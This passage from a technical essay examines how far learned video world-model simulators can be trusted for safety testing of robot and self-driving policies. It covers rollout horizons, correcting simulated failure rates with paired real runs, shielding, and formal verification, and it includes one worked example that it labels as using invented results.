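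Both budgets treat every error as potentially harmful, but most errors are harmless. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a policy for the video game Pong that scored 21 in its simulator but only 15 in a version where the screen sometimes went black. They replaced the faulty steps with simulated ones in different combinations and recalculated the score. Only two of the fifteen blackouts had caused the loss, and one of them came 64 steps before the agent lost the point. The method can't lengthen a budget in advance because it explains a failure only after it has happened, but engineers can use it to find which kind of error to remove before the next test.

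### How long driving simulators follow commands

Safety engineers have procedures for deciding when to trust a conventional simulator. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to simulators that generate video. Its "admissibility ladder" has five levels, and a simulator has to pass each one before it can qualify for the next.

| Level | What the developers have to show | What a simulated verdict is worth |
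|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays coherent | Nothing |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Nothing yet about reality |
| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions are valid within stated conditions and a stated rollout length, and the simulator refuses anything outside them | Valid within those limits |
| L3, failure-attributable | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | Failures are explainable, but verdicts outside the limits still don't count |
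| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Simulated results correlate with real ones inside the limits | Evidence of safety inside the limits |

The team tested two driving simulators, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, on the lower levels. They gave each one 400 starting clips with a commanded path, such as a left curve, then used a separate model to recover the car's path from the generated video. They defined the horizon as the longest time over which the average distance between the commanded and recovered paths stayed within 1.8 metres, half the width of a US lane. The horizon was 1.6 seconds for Vista and 3.2 seconds for Epona. Vista's video was more realistic by two standard measures, but it carried out the commanded manoeuvre in only 33% of clips, compared with 54% for Epona.

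Oefinger and colleagues warn that these horizons show how long the simulators follow commands, "not validity against reality". A simulated car could follow its path perfectly while a pedestrian walks through the car. Therefore, neither simulator has reached L2.

Even the horizon for following commands may be too long for a safety claim. The 1.8 metres is the drift averaged over all clips and all times up to the horizon. If drift grows steadily, the typical drift at the horizon is twice that, a full lane width, and it is larger in some clips. But the model that recovers the path is off by 0.77 metres on real video, so part of the measured drift may come from that model rather than the simulators.

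L4 also requires less than a strong safety claim does, since a high correlation doesn't show that the failure rates are right. The ladder would be more useful if its top level specified the claim as well as the conditions, since a simulator might qualify for L4 when used for ranking but not when used to show that failures are absent.

### A skill horizon for failures

Both budgets are based on worst cases. Weather forecasters measure how far ahead their forecasts beat a simple reference forecast, and agent testers could do the same for predictions of failure. The procedure below is an illustration with invented results, not an established method.

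The engineers collect 3,000 real turns driven by the policy they want to test, 90 of which end in a clip. For each turn, they mark the moment when the load passes the upright, whether or not it touches. They start the simulator from the real images recorded 10 steps before that moment and let the policy drive 50 simulated runs. The share that end in a clip is the forecast probability. They repeat this from 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200 steps before. At each depth, they compute the Brier score and compare it with the score for always forecasting 3%, the base rate in other turns by the same policy. They estimate the uncertainty by resampling the real turns, because extra simulated runs of the same turn add no new real outcomes.

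| Depth in steps | Skill over the base rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| 150 | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.06 |

The horizon is the last depth before the lower limit reaches zero, here 100 steps or ten seconds. With only 300 turns and nine clips, the same simulator would have intervals about three times as wide and a horizon of about 50 steps, so a small test gives a cautious answer. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, the engineers must also include the clean turns and choose the starting points without looking at the outcomes.

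Predicting failures well 10 steps ahead may prove little, because the last real image may already show the load leaning toward the upright. A stricter test would compare the simulator with a classifier that predicts failures from the starting images alone. If the simulator does no better than the classifier, the rollout has added nothing to the prediction.

Researchers have published parts of this procedure. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) divides a simulator's error by the error from assuming that nothing moves. The ratio rose from 0.066 after one prediction to 0.189 after 15 predictions, or 75 environment steps, so the simulator's error was still less than a fifth of the error from that assumption. The test used recorded actions and scored predicted states, not failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) scores predictions at 25%, 50% and 75% of the length of a robot's run.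 At 75%, extra training raised the share of failures the model caught from 53% to 70%, with false alarms on 10% of successful runs. But those runs were also in the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do on new ones.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | What the simulated runs have to provide | Real testing still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can fail in this way | One failed run, at any depth | Replay the situation, several times if the outcome varies |
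| Policy A fails less often than policy B | A gap larger than the difference between the simulator's errors for A and B | Real runs of both policies, especially if they are close, and fresh ones for the winner |
| The agent fails on about 3% of runs | Results that match real ones run by run | Paired runs of the tested policy, to correct the rate |
| The agent fails on fewer than 1% of runs | Clean runs within a depth budget that someone can justify, in a simulator known to show this failure | Otherwise, about 300 clean real runs |

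A predicted failure may be real even if a replay doesn't reproduce it. If the real robot clips the shelf on one attempt in five, five attempts will all miss the shelf about a third of the time. When a replay does fail, the engineers should also check what went wrong, since Zhang and colleagues found that simulators often place a failure at the wrong stage.

A simulator can still rank policies correctly over quite deep rollouts. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) tested four robot policies for up to 113 steps, and its simulator ranked them in the expected order of ability. However, its success rates differed from the real reference by 15.1 percentage points on average, and those of four other simulators differed by 20.6 to 42.1. The ranking is also uncertain because each policy had only 36 simulated runs, and the two in the middle, at 55.6% and 58.3%, were separated by one successful run.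 In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), where runs could last 40 seconds, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.87 after the team had trained the simulator further on real robot data.

Simulated success rates can be accurate too. The simulator in *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as a physics simulator, and its success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The policies' success rates in the physics simulator ranged from 29% to 85%, so an error of 2.8 points is small for choosing among them. But it is almost the whole failure rate of a robot that clips a shelf on 3% of turns. The competing simulator in that study was least accurate for the three best policies, the ones a company would most want to install. It underestimated their success rates by 12 to 18 points.

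### Correcting the simulated rate with real runs

A simulator with a wrong failure rate can still save real testing if the engineers measure its error. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots under the name SureSim. With $n$ paired runs and $N$ further simulated ones, the basic estimate of the real rate is

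$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f'_j,$$

where $Y_i$ is the real outcome of a paired run, $f_i$ is the simulated outcome, and $f'_j$ is the outcome of a further simulated run. Suppose the simulator shows clips on 2% of 10,000 turns. In 500 paired turns, the real robot clips a shelf 15 times (3%) and the simulated robot 9 times (1.8%). The simulator's rate was 1.2 points too low on the paired turns, so the corrected estimate is 3.2%.

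This estimate is right on average at any rollout depth because the paired runs measure the simulator's error, but it saves fewer real runs as depth increases. If simulated outcomes become unrelated to real ones, the correction is at least as uncertain as a plain count of real failures.

The simulator has to match the real robot on individual runs, not just on average. Suppose both the real and the simulated robot clip a shelf on 3% of turns. If none of the simulated clips fall on the same turns as the real ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is twice that of a plain count. The simulator starts to help once slightly more than half of its clips fall on the same turns as real ones. If 80% do, the company needs about 40% as many real turns as a plain count would for the same precision, provided it runs enough simulated ones.

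Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm picking up about 120 objects, using a physics simulator rather than a learned one. They used 60 paired trials at a time. For one policy, simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was more than 20%. When they left out one of that second policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

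These savings are useful for measuring general ability, but not yet for measuring safety. In the better case, adding 700 simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 percentage points to 16. Beyond a certain number, more simulations didn't narrow it further, because the 60 paired trials limited how narrow it could get. An interval 16 points wide can't distinguish a robot that fails on 1% of turns from one that fails on 10%.

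Two extensions deal with unpaired data and repeated checking. *X4Val* (2026) learns how to relate simulated or older data, such as data from an earlier version of the policy, to the real results without needing a matching real run for each case. This would suit a company that has months of recordings but few turns by the new policy. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulated results with confidence limits that remain valid however often the testers look. With an ordinary 95% interval, engineers who check after every turn and stop as soon as the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. The paper's demonstrations use synthetic examples.

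The formula also corrects for mistakes in judging the simulated videos. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, counts these mistakes as a second source of error. The real outcomes still have to come from a reliable source, such as a person at the shelf.

### Starting again from real states

Since errors build up over a rollout, the engineers could divide a recorded 200-step turn into ten 20-step pieces and start the simulator from a real image at the beginning of each. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and adds 1 mm, the position error after 20 steps is at most 57 mm, which is within a 100 mm clearance.

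Replanning from real observations can raise a planner's success rate considerably. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked 30 steps ahead succeeded in 36% of episodes when it relied only on its own predictions, and in 52% when it replanned from a new observation after each step. With five-step rollouts, the same change raised success only from 23% to 30%, because a short rollout gave the planner little information about a distant goal.

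However, restarting doesn't let the simulator bound failure probabilities over more steps. The failure probability for the whole turn is at most the sum over the ten pieces, and the total model error can be as large over ten pieces of 20 steps as over one run of 200. Restarting also takes more runs to reach the same limit, because a thousand clean runs of each piece give an upper limit of 0.3% per piece, which adds up to 3% for the turn. The advantage is that the simulator only has to be accurate near states that really occurred.

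Those states have to come from the new policy, because the old policy's recordings may contain no swaying loads. The company could collect them by running the new policy with a foam load, if the foam sways like the real load.

### Ending in a safe state

A 25-step rollout without a failure doesn't show that step 26 is safe, because the load may be swinging toward the upright when the simulation ends. To conclude anything about later steps, the engineers need each rollout to end in a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still with a steady load.

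The robot can then use short rollouts to stay safe on a long route. Suppose the simulator can be trusted for 25 steps and the robot needs 15 to stop and steady its load. Before each move, the robot simulates up to ten steps of normal driving followed by a stop. If the simulated run keeps enough clearance, the robot makes the move. If not, it carries out the stop from its last successful check. As long as the simulator is reliable over those 25 steps, the robot has a checked way to stop, however long the route. But the risk of an error grows with the number of checks. If each check has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 200 checks is wrong is about 2%.

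Goodall and Belardinelli use a similar arrangement, which they call shielding. A learned simulator predicts a limited number of steps ahead, and a cautious backup policy takes over if the risk of breaking a safety rule is too high. On one simulated navigation task, their simplest version broke the rules about 9,400 times during a million frames of training, compared with about 25,000 for a similar method without the shield. The argument for safety after the backup policy takes over assumes that this policy has already learned to be safe, but it was still learning during those frames.

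Which end states are safe depends on the agent. A robot that has stopped in an empty aisle is probably safe, but it isn't safe for a car to stop in the fast lane of a motorway. For the returns agent described earlier, a safe end state might be a refund drafted and waiting for a person's approval, because the agent can't take back money it has already sent.

### Proofs about a simulated world

Simulated runs without failures don't show what would happen from untested starting points. Formal verification covers these by calculating limits on everything the system could do from a whole range of starting states. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, do this for a car braking before a stationary obstacle. The car's motion follows known equations, and a learned model generates the camera image for each position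 and lighting condition. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using an older greyscale image generator, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. Using their own colour model, they proved 4,677 safe and found failures in 3,498, leaving the rest undecided.

The proofs cover 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. The highest starting speed is 30 metres a second, and the car in their equations slows by 2.53 metres a second every second even without braking. It therefore stops within 11.86 seconds, just before the proof period ends. Since a stationary car can't hit a stationary obstacle, the result also holds for all later times. The same paper describes an aircraft that taxis at a constant speed for 16 seconds. It is still moving at the end, so a proof for that period would not cover what happens afterwards.

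Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the generated images, and that no formal result connects those images to a real camera. They trained and tested the image model on frames from a conventional driving simulator. Geng and colleagues' certificates likewise cover a simulated loop over a fixed number of steps. A proof removes the sampling error, which in the warehouse example would extend the depth budget from 70 steps to 100. The simulator's error sets the remaining limit, and no proof carried out inside the simulator can reduce that error.
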